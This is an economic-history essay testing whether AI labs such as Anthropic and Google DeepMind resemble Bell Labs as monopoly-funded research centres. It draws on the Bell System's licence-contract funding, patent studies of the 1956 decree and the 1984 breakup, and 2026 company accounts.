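# Monopoly rents and basic research: Bell Labs as an analogy for AI labs

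## Histories and budget records: how the telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs

Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) was the research and development organisation of the Bell System, the group of companies under the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) that ran most American telephone service until 1984. It opened in New York in 1925 and later moved most of its staff to New Jersey. Its researchers invented the transistor in December 1947. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published what is now called information theory, which underlies digital networks. Bell Labs also produced early lasers, the silicon solar cell and the Unix operating system.

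Bell Labs' parent company was a regulated monopoly. Governments let it be the main or only supplier of telephone service and in return controlled its prices and duties. Some of the work it paid for was basic research, which is done to understand something rather than to develop a particular product. Some writers have described AI labs, the companies or divisions that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a present-day equivalent. These writers hope that concentrated wealth will again pay for fundamental research. Some also hope it will pay for safety research, meaning work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not.

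### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The results of basic research leak to others, so firms that face competition spend too little on it.
2. A firm with a secure monopoly can afford it. Such a firm earns a monopoly rent, meaning profit above what it could earn if it faced competition, and no rival can undercut it by skipping the research.
3. The Bell System was such a firm, and it paid for the transistor and information theory.
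4. AI labs are now rich enough to do the same, for basic research in general and for safety research in particular.

The point about leakage is standard economics. Basic research is close to a public good because one person's use of a finding leaves no less of it for others, and the discoverer can hardly stop them from using it. Suppose a project costs $10 million and will bring $50 million in benefits, of which the firm paying for it can collect $6 million. Society would gain, but the firm would lose $4 million, so it declines. *The Next Bell Labs*, an online essay about which companies could host a new laboratory of this kind, credits the reasoning to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson. It gives the example of the transistor, where AT&T collected only a small fraction of the worldwide value.

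The same essay argues that AT&T's monopoly rents funded fundamental research, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now hold "a different kind of monopoly", over computing clusters and engineering talent. It acknowledges that AI labs still depend on outside investors and must compete to survive, whereas Bell Labs had a parent company with a broad mandate and regulated returns. Quartz, a business news site, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the Trump administration all want to recreate Bell Labs. This is Quartz's own description of their plans, and it covers new research ventures such as Episteme and Periodic Labs as well as the AI labs.

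People have defended the claim about safety research on separate grounds. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that in the early 2010s organisations such as DeepMind gave researchers more resources, dedicated time and prestige for safety research than universities could. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against taking jobs at AI labs but credits the labs with landmark papers and a significant portion of the world's interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model.

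### Gertner's explanation of the success

Much of the popular picture of Bell Labs comes from *The Idea Factory*, a 2012 history by the journalist Jon Gertner. In a Wall Street Journal article, *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, Gertner (2026) reexamined why Bell Labs succeeded. The article does not mention AI labs, but it gives the fullest short account of what a successor would have to reproduce.

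Bell Labs employed about 15,000 people in the late 1960s and about 25,000 in the early 1980s, when its budget reached $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's dollars. Its steady funding mattered most during the Depression, when Mervin Kelly, a young manager who later became president of Bell Labs, toured the country offering jobs to physicists while most universities and companies could not. The people hired in those years included William Shockley, Gerald Pearson and John Pierce, who went on to work on the transistor, the solar cell and the first communications satellite. Physics World's review of the book also traced the hiring to monopoly profits, and added that university jobs then paid badly.

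The telephone network also supplied endless hard practical problems. Arno Penzias, one of the laboratory's Nobel laureates, described it to Gertner as "a problem-rich environment". The telephone company had to work out how to carry a call from New York to London, then a million calls a day, and then how to bill for them. Pierce, who spent 35 years at Bell Labs, explained its success in similar terms: "Someone depended on them for something" (quoted in the Good Science Project's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*).

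With no competitor close behind, Bell Labs engineers also had time to work on an idea for decades. Staff first sketched a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s.

Gertner, though, calls Bell Labs' connection to a factory and a working network its "ultimate secret". Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer, could build what the researchers designed, and the telephone companies would install it. Gertner tells of Morris Tanenbaum, a researcher assigned in the early 1950s to find a better transistor material than germanium, a rare metal. After months of frustration, Tanenbaum got a silicon version to work in March 1955 and wrote in the laboratory notebook that it "should be a cinch to make". Bell Labs managers did not count something as an innovation until the company had manufactured it and put it to use at scale.

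This is somewhat at odds with what Gertner wrote in 2012. In a New York Times essay excerpted by Physics Today, he said the teams behind the laser, the transistor and the solar cell "were not seeking profits. They were seeking understanding." The emphasis in 2026 is on a research staff who knew they were working for a business. Both can be true, since a physicist may want to understand a semiconductor while the telephone company wants a better amplifier. But if having a telephone network that could use the research mattered as much as the money, a rich company without one would not get the same results by spending the same amount, and the fourth premise mentions only wealth.

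### From the telephone bill to the laboratory

The Bell System's 23 local operating companies collected money from subscribers, and each paid AT&T under an agreement called the licence contract. In return, AT&T gave advice and assistance and promised to carry on fundamental research that all the companies could benefit from. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979), the arrangement had existed in similar form since 1918. Until October 1974 the charge was a flat one percent of a company's adjusted revenue. After that, AT&T set it each year based on a study of its actual costs.

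Part of the fee stayed with AT&T's head office and the rest went to Bell Labs. *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit*, a news report in Physics Today in February 1976, puts the laboratory's part at about half. The California commission found about 40 percent for the year it examined. The news report also gives the whole of Bell Labs' income for 1975:

| Source of income | Millions of dollars | Share |
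|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 223.5 | 34.1% |
| Western Electric | 320.2 | 48.8% |
| Operating companies, directly | 62.5 | 9.5% |
| Government | 49.5 | 7.5% |
| Other | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Total | 656.5 | 100% |

AT&T's $223.5 million covered all research and what the Bell System called fundamental development. Western Electric's larger sum paid for the design and development of specific equipment. The total was close to the entire 1976 budget ($710 million) of the National Science Foundation, the federal agency for basic science. That comparison overstates Bell Labs' spending on open-ended science, because two thirds of its money went to other things.

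The AT&T third of the budget paid for basic research, but also for applied research, systems engineering (planning how the parts of the network should fit together), quality assurance and patent administration. Two accountants on the California commission's staff spent two years on the licence contract, but the commission still ended up without figures that separated basic research from applied research or systems engineering. We therefore know only that basic research received less than a third of the budget.

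Subscribers paid little for Bell Labs. Under the flat rate, about ten cents of a $10 bill went to AT&T, and four or five of those cents went on to Bell Labs. The change of method in 1974 raised the charge steeply. Pacific Telephone, the Bell company in California, paid $29.6 million in 1974, $46.7 million in 1975 and $69.4 million in 1977, when the payment equalled 2.08 percent of its operating expenses. If 40 to 50 percent still went to Bell Labs, research and fundamental development took roughly eight to ten cents of every $10 that Pacific spent. The share of subscribers' bills was somewhat smaller, because the bills also covered the investors' return.

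*The Next Bell Labs* puts "blue-sky research" at about one percent of AT&T's revenue. That looks too high, at least for the decades of the flat fee, when the operating companies paid one percent in total. That payment also covered the head office, and the laboratory spent much of its share on other work.

N. Bruce Hannay, the Bell Labs vice-president for research, explained to Physics Today why the telephone companies paid for basic research rather than the manufacturer. He said nobody could tell how much of a solid-state physics programme belonged in the price of a particular switch, and trying to work it out "could end up in an endless problem". A general levy on revenue avoided this problem and also gave researchers some freedom. Hannay said that managers sized each field by its likely interest to the Bell System but were generous about what might be relevant, so the laboratory had people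 in astrophysics, psychology and economics. It excluded experimental high-energy physics.

### A monopoly rent or a charge on customers?

The second premise treats the research money as a rent, a slice of surplus profit that the owners chose to spend on science. The way regulators set telephone prices suggests something else. Under rate-of-return regulation a commission works out how much revenue a company may collect:

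allowed revenue = expenses + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × invested capital)

A hypothetical company with $1 billion of invested capital and a permitted return of 8 percent can earn $80 million for its investors. If its expenses are $300 million and depreciation and taxes are $60 million each, it may collect $500 million in revenue. If it then spends $5 million on research and the commission accepts that as a proper expense, allowed revenue rises to $505 million. Customers pay for the research, and investors still get their $80 million.

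The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) describes the funding as a tax on the operating companies' service revenues, which state regulators approved. According to the report, the tax was more than enough to support "unfettered investigations" for almost six decades. The word "tax" fits because subscribers could avoid the charge only by giving up the telephone.

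AT&T's owners may even have gained slightly. The licence contract billed the local companies for AT&T's costs plus a return on the capital AT&T had invested in providing the services. Customers paid for Western Electric's development spending less directly. The manufacturer had to recover it in the price of equipment, and the equipment then became part of the local companies' invested capital, on which customers paid both depreciation and a return.

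Monopoly still mattered. In a competitive market, a company that added several cents to every bill for research with distant payoffs would risk losing customers to one that did not. The company may also have earned some true rent, if commissions set the permitted return higher than investors needed. But the second premise needs rewording, because the monopoly gave Bell Labs captive customers and regulators who let the company charge them, and even a very rich company can lack both.

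The California case raises doubts about how firmly the regulators consented. The California Public Utilities Commission had to decide how much of Pacific's payments the company could reasonably charge to its customers. Its staff argued that much of the work at Bell Labs was product development for Western Electric. Rival manufacturers had to recover their research costs in their prices, but telephone subscribers paid for some of Western Electric's research, so the company could look cheaper than it was. Pacific replied that the commission had no power to rewrite contracts within the Bell System.

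The commission agreed that subscribers should not supply "captive" funding for products that competed with those of other firms, but accepted that it could neither stop the payments nor set Western Electric's prices. It found that basic and applied research were equally useful to telephone customers and to the design and marketing of competitive products, so customers should pay for only half. It also allowed only half the cost of systems engineering, in part because the Bell side had refused to disclose some of the project papers, but it allowed quality assurance in full. For the year under examination, the expense that Pacific could pass on for the whole licence contract fell from $40.2 million to $32.6 million.

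Pacific still owed AT&T the full fee, so the disallowed half of the research cost had to come out of the return to Pacific's owners, and AT&T held about 90 percent of Pacific's stock. In California, from 1979, the Bell System therefore paid for part of its basic research as the second premise describes, which it had not needed to do for most of the laboratory's great years.

### Inventions that waited

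The historians' reservations concern what the Bell System did with the research. The National Research Council admired the research and regretted its decline, but did not recommend a return to the old structure. The Bell System barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines until the government forced a change, and many people thought the ban stifled innovation. With little pressure to improve its services quickly, the company also adopted some Bell Labs technologies very slowly or not at all.

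Tim Wu, a law professor, gives the starkest example in *The Master Switch* (2010). In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a telephone answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T's management ended the research and kept it secret. Wu says the managers feared that people would trust and use the telephone less if a machine could record what they said. A firm in a competitive market might have had the same fear, but it could not have counted on its rivals to hold back too.

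Cellular telephony is harder to judge. Gertner presents the thirty years between the first sketch and the Chicago trial as an example of patience, but a critic could just as well call them a delay. The company was only partly responsible, because the Federal Communications Commission resisted the idea for years and began to set aside radio frequencies for it only in the early 1970s. The first commercial service later opened in Tokyo.

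Bell Labs also made clear misjudgements. Its Picturephone of the 1960s was clumsy and too expensive, and its managers saw no value in the Arpanet, the military research network from which the internet grew. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Jon Gertner* (2012), Gertner said the main drawback of the model was that when a country relies on one organisation, a bet on the wrong technology can cost billions.

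### One laboratory as evidence

Bell Labs shows that a monopoly can support basic research of the highest quality for half a century. It is much weaker evidence that monopolies tend to do so, because people remember Bell Labs for its success, while protected companies that paid dividends and discovered nothing don't become the subject of popular histories.

Telephone systems in other countries offer a rough comparison. Hannay pointed out in 1976 that governments ran most of them. They presumably had captive customers too, yet according to Gertner, telephone companies elsewhere did not fund early solid-state research or mathematicians like Shannon. So a protected market was not enough to produce this kind of research. Hannay's explanation was that the foreign systems generally had no manufacturing arm. Gertner would add Kelly's management as a reason, and quotes John Mayo, a later president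 of Bell Labs, who said that one can only speculate about why Kelly's generation invested so heavily in "the unknown". Mayo thought they probably understood the danger that competitors would take up their inventions and improve on them. The danger was real, since the company had to share or license its patents, from 1956 under an antitrust decree.

Public money also funded Bell Labs. Government work supplied only 7.5 percent of its income in 1975, but Gertner told Physics Today that military work made up 40 percent of the budget in some years. Work on radar and missile defence produced ideas and materials that the telephone business could use. Bell Labs was also lucky in its timing, because electronics was young and there was no Silicon Valley to lure away the best engineers. Since all these conditions were present at once, this single case cannot show how much the monopoly contributed.

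In the summer of 1974, a few months before the Justice Department filed the suit that led to the 1984 breakup, Bell Labs president William Baker told a Senate subcommittee that "disintegration of the Bell System will destroy Bell Laboratories". He said the idea that the lab could survive on its own would be laughable if it were not so sinister. Baker was defending his employer, but the breakup let later researchers test his prediction.

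## Patent studies: what happened when the monopoly was limited and then broken up

Baker's prediction was about Bell Labs, but the argument that monopoly is good for research also depends on what happened to invention elsewhere. Economists have used patent records to measure invention in both places after the government limited the Bell System's monopoly in 1956 and after it broke the company up in 1984.

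### Schumpeter and Arrow

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with some protection from competition do the most to advance technology. They have profits to spend on research, they can survive a failed project, and they can expect to keep more of the gains from a successful one. If Schumpeter was right, weakening a monopoly should reduce innovation.

Kenneth Arrow, whose 1962 paper also set out the leakage problem, gave a reason to expect the opposite. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from a product and could invent a better one that would earn $120 million. The new product would displace the old one, so the monopolist would gain only $20 million a year. A newcomer with no old product to lose could gain the whole $120 million. If the development cost is equivalent to $50 million a year, only the newcomer will go ahead. Economists call this the replacement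 effect. The usual Bell example is the answering machine that AT&T kept secret in the 1930s.

But Arrow's newcomer must be able to reach customers. If the Bell companies refused to connect a firm's better telephone to their lines, the firm had almost nobody to sell it to. Economists call this kind of exclusion "foreclosure", and it explains much of what the patent studies found.

### The 1956 decree

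The Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric in January 1949. It wanted to separate Western Electric from the telephone companies and split it into three competing firms. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied hard for AT&T. In January 1956 the two sides settled on roughly the terms AT&T had proposed in 1954. In *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, a ruling on what the settlement meant, Biunno (1981) noted that the case had settled without the court hearing testimony or deciding any question of fact or law.

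The decree left the Bell System intact. The company had to license all its existing patents royalty-free to anyone who asked, except RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already exchanged licences with it. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. It also had to stay out of every business other than telecommunications, and the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that the company would sell a subsidiary that made sound equipment for films.

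The decree does not seem to have obliged AT&T to spend a fixed share of its revenue on research, though people sometimes say it did. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes only two remedies in the decree, the licensing of patents and the ban on other businesses. AT&T's reported research spending stayed near 0.5 percent of its operating revenue from 1949 to 1960, but it was at that level well before the decree. Watzinger and colleagues attribute Bell's continued investment to rate-of-return regulation. The belief that the decree set a spending requirement may come from the licence contract, which had a flat charge of one percent.

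The decree made 7,820 patents free to license, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Because of the company's war work and basic research, 58 percent of them had their main use outside telecommunications, in fields where Bell sold nothing. Watzinger and colleagues could therefore compare the effect of free licences in a market Bell controlled with the effect in markets it did not.

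"How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation: Bell Labs and the 1956 Consent Decree" measures the decree's effect by counting citations. A patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations to a Bell patent give a rough count of the inventions that followed from it. The study compares 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents owned by others, matched by year, technical field and number of citations up to 1949. Until 1954 the two groups were cited at about the same rate. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more often than the comparison predicted, at about 0.135 citations per patent each year instead of 0.115. If all the freed patents behaved like the sample, that amounts to nearly 1,000 extra citations. The rise began a year before the decree, when companies could already have known that free licences were likely.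 It faded around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

About 70 percent of the increase came from individual inventors and from small firms that had only recently begun to patent. Their citations to Bell patents rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, with lower rates for companies that could offer patents in exchange, which start-ups usually could not. The companies that the decree exempted are a useful check because they gained nothing from it, and their citations to Bell patents did not rise.

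Within telecommunications, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Small manufacturers could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but the Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and still refused to connect other firms' telephones.

These percentages come from the 2017 working paper, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues' *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), also found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's summary of the published article, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), dates the divergence to 1956 instead of 1955 and values the extra patents at up to $5.8 billion, compared with $5.7 billion in the working paper. Both estimates are upper limits because they assume nobody would have made the later inventions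 without the free licences. However, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, put the rise in citations at only 7 percent.

The monopoly paid for the transistor, as the third premise says, but the National Research Council attributes the creation of the semiconductor industry to the mandatory licensing of Bell's patent under the decree. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, likewise said that the 1949 lawsuit allowed the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started" (quoted by Watzinger and colleagues).

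Bell Labs grew after losing control of its old patents, from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. Bell built on its own earlier patents slightly less than before, and it moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could now enter. It could still charge telephone subscribers for research and earn royalties on new inventions. A company that depended on patent income might have cut back much more. The government had spread a monopolist's discoveries without losing the laboratory, but had done little for competition in telephones.

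### The 1984 breakup

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued again. It accused the Bell System of refusing to connect rival long-distance carriers and rival equipment to its local networks, and of steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. By then the ban on entering other businesses had become a nuisance to AT&T, because telephone and computer equipment were converging. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, suggest that the company may have accepted the breakup partly to escape the ban. The settlement formally amended the 1956 decree, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered it as the *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982).

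The breakup turned the local telephone companies into seven independent regional companies. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, and they could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. Western Electric's share of the regional companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of American firms making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

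Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the effect on invention using difference-in-differences. For example, if telecommunications patents rose from 100 to 150 a year after the breakup, while patents in similar fields rose from 100 to 130, the method would attribute 20 of the 50 extra patents to the breakup. This assumes that telecommunications patents would otherwise have grown as much as patents in the similar fields. They classed a narrow technical field as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and compared these fields with others in the same branch of the patent classification. Patenting in the two groups grew in parallel until 1982, when the parties announced the breakup, and then diverged.

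Bell itself had no obvious twin for comparison, so they used a synthetic control. This is a weighted mix of other companies, chosen because its past record comes closest to the record of the company under study. The best match for Bell's patent count was 49 percent IBM, 40 percent Kodak and 11 percent General Electric. The main estimates cover 1982 to 1990:

| Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
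| Telecommunications patents, all US inventors | +19.0% | +7.0% to +31.1% |
| The same, without Bell companies | +20.8% | +7.7% to +34.0% |
| Bell companies' patents, per year | −107 | −148 to −67 |
| Bell companies' most-cited patents, per year | +16 | +13 to +19 |
| Variety of technologies, all US inventors | +7.0% | +1.2% to +12.8% |
| Variety of technologies, without Bell companies | +8.9% | +3.9% to +14.9% |

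The 19 percent rise was 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all American patents at the time. Firms that already held patents in the same branch of technology produced about half of the increase. They evidently had the expertise before 1982 but lacked access to the customers. The variety figures are the number of the patent office's narrowest categories that received at least one patent in a given year. New telecommunications patents also cited Bell's older patents about a quarter less often, so inventors seem to have been trying approaches that Bell had not.

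Bell's own patenting fell by 24 percent, as Schumpeter would have expected. But its most-cited patents, those in the top tenth for their field and year, increased, which Watzinger and Schnitzer take as a sign that the replacement effect had been holding Bell back. This result calls for some caution because General Motors and DuPont make up more than half of the comparison mix for these patents, and a car maker is probably a poor proxy for a telephone laboratory. The safer conclusion is that Bell's most-cited patents did not decline.

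The United States set up a new appeals court for patent cases in 1982, which may have encouraged companies to file more patents, and software became patentable at about the same time. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data-processing patents, the increase in patents was still 16.1 percent. Research spending at telecommunications companies outside the Bell family also rose from about 4 to about 6 percent of sales in 1983, so the companies were doing more research, not just filing more patents.

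Watzinger and Schnitzer also studied Standard Oil, which had used its hold on pipelines and railway contracts to shut out other refiners. After a court split the company into 34 parts in 1911, patents in oil-related fields rose 14.9 percent more than in comparable fields (95% interval 5.3 to 24.6). The old records rarely name a patent's owner, so they classed a field as oil-related if any patent filed in it between 1931 and 1940 had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name. The evidence here is weaker, partly because selecting fields by what inventors were doing twenty years later tends to pick out fields that grew. The spread of the motor car would also have encouraged oil research even without the breakup.

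### What patents leave out

One objection is that patents do not measure basic research. Shannon published information theory as a journal article, so a patent count would miss it. In the breakup study, Watzinger and Schnitzer explain that Bell's commitment to basic science led its researchers to patent in many unrelated fields, often only once. They used the five-patent minimum to filter those inventions out, which makes sense in a study of telecommunications but removes some of the work people most admire Bell Labs for.

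They do offer some evidence on basic science. Four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the main prize in computing, went to people for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. They also quote a 1989 magazine article, which reported that AT&T's research and development budget had grown from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, and that Bell Labs still spent about 10 percent of its budget on basic research. The prizes show that the laboratory did not collapse. They are weaker evidence of how basic research fared after the breakup, because AT&T had hired many of these scientists before it. The experiment behind the 1998 physics prize, for example, was published in 1982, before the breakup took effect.

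The National Research Council's report gives counts of researchers, collected by A. Michael Noll, for all the companies that descended from the Bell System:

| Year | Researchers |
|---|---|
| 1960 | about 1,000 |
| 1981 | 1,200 |
| 1997 | about 1,920 |
| 2001 | 1,570 |

On this measure, Baker was wrong for at least the first decade. The number of researchers rose by 60 percent between 1981 and 1997, then fell by 18 percent by 2001, when it was still higher than before the breakup. These companies' R&D spending grew from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, real spending hardly changed, because consumer prices nearly doubled.

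A headcount also does not show what the researchers were working on, and the National Research Council thought their work had become more short-term. The breakup ended the licence contract, so the local companies no longer paid for Bell Labs. AT&T could still charge part of its research to its telephone revenue, but it now had to compete with MCI and Sprint while long-distance prices fell. The council dates the decline of "long-term, unfettered, fundamental research" at Bell Labs from this point. The regional companies set up a joint laboratory, Bellcore, and agreed to fund it for an initial period of about five to seven years. They later sold it, and it had to look for outside customers and radically change its research programme.

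AT&T split again at the end of 1995, this time by choice. Most of Bell Labs went to a new equipment maker, Lucent Technologies, and about a quarter of the research staff stayed with AT&T. Lucent continued to spend roughly one percent of its revenue on Bell Labs, which the council considered good practice for a large equipment vendor. But Lucent's revenue was shrinking by the early 2000s, and that one percent had to pay for work on customers' immediate needs as well as basic science.

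The council's account is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of people who knew the industry. There is no yearly record of how much open-ended research the Bell companies did before and after 1984 to compare with the patent counts. The two findings are compatible. The breakup could have produced more telecommunications inventions, from more firms, while making it harder for any one firm to pay for physics that might be useful in twenty years. More competition helps with Arrow's replacement effect, which concerns products that a firm could sell, but may well worsen his leakage problem, which concerns discoveries that a firm can't keep to itself.

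### The decline of science in other large firms

Companies that had never been part of the Bell System also retreated from basic research. Noahpinion's *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs* summarises a 2019 paper on this trend by the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh. American businesses still spend heavily on research and development, but a growing share goes to development. DuPont's laboratories and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto declined as Bell Labs did, although no court broke up either company in the 1980s.

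Arora and colleagues give two main reasons. The government paid for much more university research and, through the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, let universities profit from licensing the results. Large companies also found it easier to buy inventions than to make them, as venture capital funded more start-ups and regulators became more tolerant of acquisitions. These companies kept some scientists mainly "to be effective buyers of knowledge". According to Noahpinion, antitrust policy also contributed, both by exposing laboratories to competition when enforcement was strict, as in the Bell case, and by letting companies acquire start-ups instead of funding laboratories when merger enforcement was lenient.

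The new division of labour also has drawbacks. Arora and colleagues argue that corporate laboratories were better than universities at bringing several disciplines together on one project, and more inclined to work on technologies with many industrial uses. The transistor is an example of both.

The breakup was therefore only one of several pressures on Bell Labs, and its effect is hard to estimate. An undivided Bell System might have sustained its research longer than DuPont or Xerox did, since it could have kept charging its subscribers for it. But MCI and others were competing for its long-distance customers before 1984, and regulators such as California's had begun to question what subscribers should pay for.

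## Accounts and research output: do AI labs resemble Bell Labs?

In Bell Labs' best decades, a charge that telephone subscribers could not avoid funded its work. Anthropic and OpenAI depend instead on sales and outside investors, while Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google, which a court has found to hold an illegal monopoly in internet search. The resemblance to Bell Labs therefore varies by lab. It also depends on how far ahead the researchers can look and how much of their work they share.

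### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Operating expenses of $17.5 billion left it with an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

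The loss alone is weak evidence, because the expenses include $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Prices and margins are a better guide to competition. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely because Anthropic had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the discounts did little to slow growth, but a local Bell company did not need discounts to keep its subscribers.

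Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

On size alone, these figures support the analogy. Bell Labs' budget in the early 1980s was worth roughly $7 billion a year in today's money, and Anthropic's reserves would cover that for twenty years. But data centres take priority for that money. Regulators usually let AT&T recover the expense of additional research from its subscribers. Anthropic's additional research leaves it with less to spend on computing, and a rival that skips the research can spend the money on a better model or a lower price.

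### Google DeepMind and the search monopoly

Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is much more like AT&T. It had an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Google Search brought in $63.4 billion, half of Alphabet's revenue.

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), the court found that Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had 6 percent. The court also found that Google charged advertisers more than it could have in a competitive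 market, which is close to the definition of a monopoly rent. If the ruling survives appeal, at least one AI lab has a parent company that earns such a rent.

It is unclear how much of Alphabet's profit is rent. The cloud business, which rents out computing power in competition with Amazon and Microsoft, earned $11.1 billion of the operating profit, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A monopolist may also spend its rent on protecting its monopoly rather than on basic research, and Google spent a good part of its search income this way. In 2021 it paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion to make Google the default search engine on their products. That was almost four times its other search costs combined, and well over three times the annual cost of Bell Labs in the early 1980s, in today's money.

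So far the courts have largely left this source of money alone. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He also imposed a six-year ban on exclusive distribution contracts for Search and the Gemini AI app, as MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reported. But he did not force Google to sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) described the limits as modest. In September 2026 Leonie Brinkema, the judge in a separate advertising technology case, also declined to break up the company. Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which had filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, criticised the outcome in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026).

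Both sides have appealed in the search case. Google argues in its appeal that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants a ban on the default payments because it says Google could otherwise use its "monopoly profits" to suppress the threat that generative AI poses to its search business. They have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

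The more immediate pressure on Alphabet is the cost of AI itself. It spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other capital goods in the quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that this was 121 percent of the cash its operations brought in. In the same quarter the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes. Its operations still covered about four fifths of the capital spending, so Luke Lango, an analyst whom Gerut quotes, exaggerated when he concluded that shareholders' money had replaced Alphabet's own cash in paying for AI. But even this very profitable company now has to raise the rest from investors.

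| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.6 billion | +$40.6 billion |
| Future spending commitments | $895 billion | $1,080 billion |
| Commitments, in years of revenue at the quarter's pace | 13.2 | 2.1 |

The figure for Alphabet's commitments comes from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The last row shows how much more Anthropic depends on future growth. Alphabet could honour its commitments from its existing business, although growth in search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third, and some investors fear that AI will replace search. If it does, Google will be in the position of Arrow's monopolist, whose new product displaces the old one.

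Google DeepMind has a rich parent, Alphabet, whose management decides its budget. But DeepMind has nothing like the licence contract, which gave Bell Labs a claim on other companies' revenue.

### Will AI labs earn rents later?

Anthropic's thin margin may only reflect a young industry that is still building. But in *Up the Stack*, an essay on who will profit from AI, Narayanan and Kapur expect that selling access to models will bring little lasting profit even once the industry matures, mainly because of the Bertrand paradox. Suppose a job costs $2 to run on either of two models that customers consider equally good. If one lab charges $3, the other can take its customers by charging $2.90, and so on until both charge about $2. Neither lab then has anything left to pay for training its model, let alone for basic research.

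Real markets usually avoid this because products differ or switching is a nuisance. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models come unusually close to the textbook case. At least three companies offer models of similar quality, customers can compare them on public tests, and software tools make switching easy. The labs also can't easily make up for low margins with volume. Investors are expected to put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover $4 trillion over five years at a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion a year.

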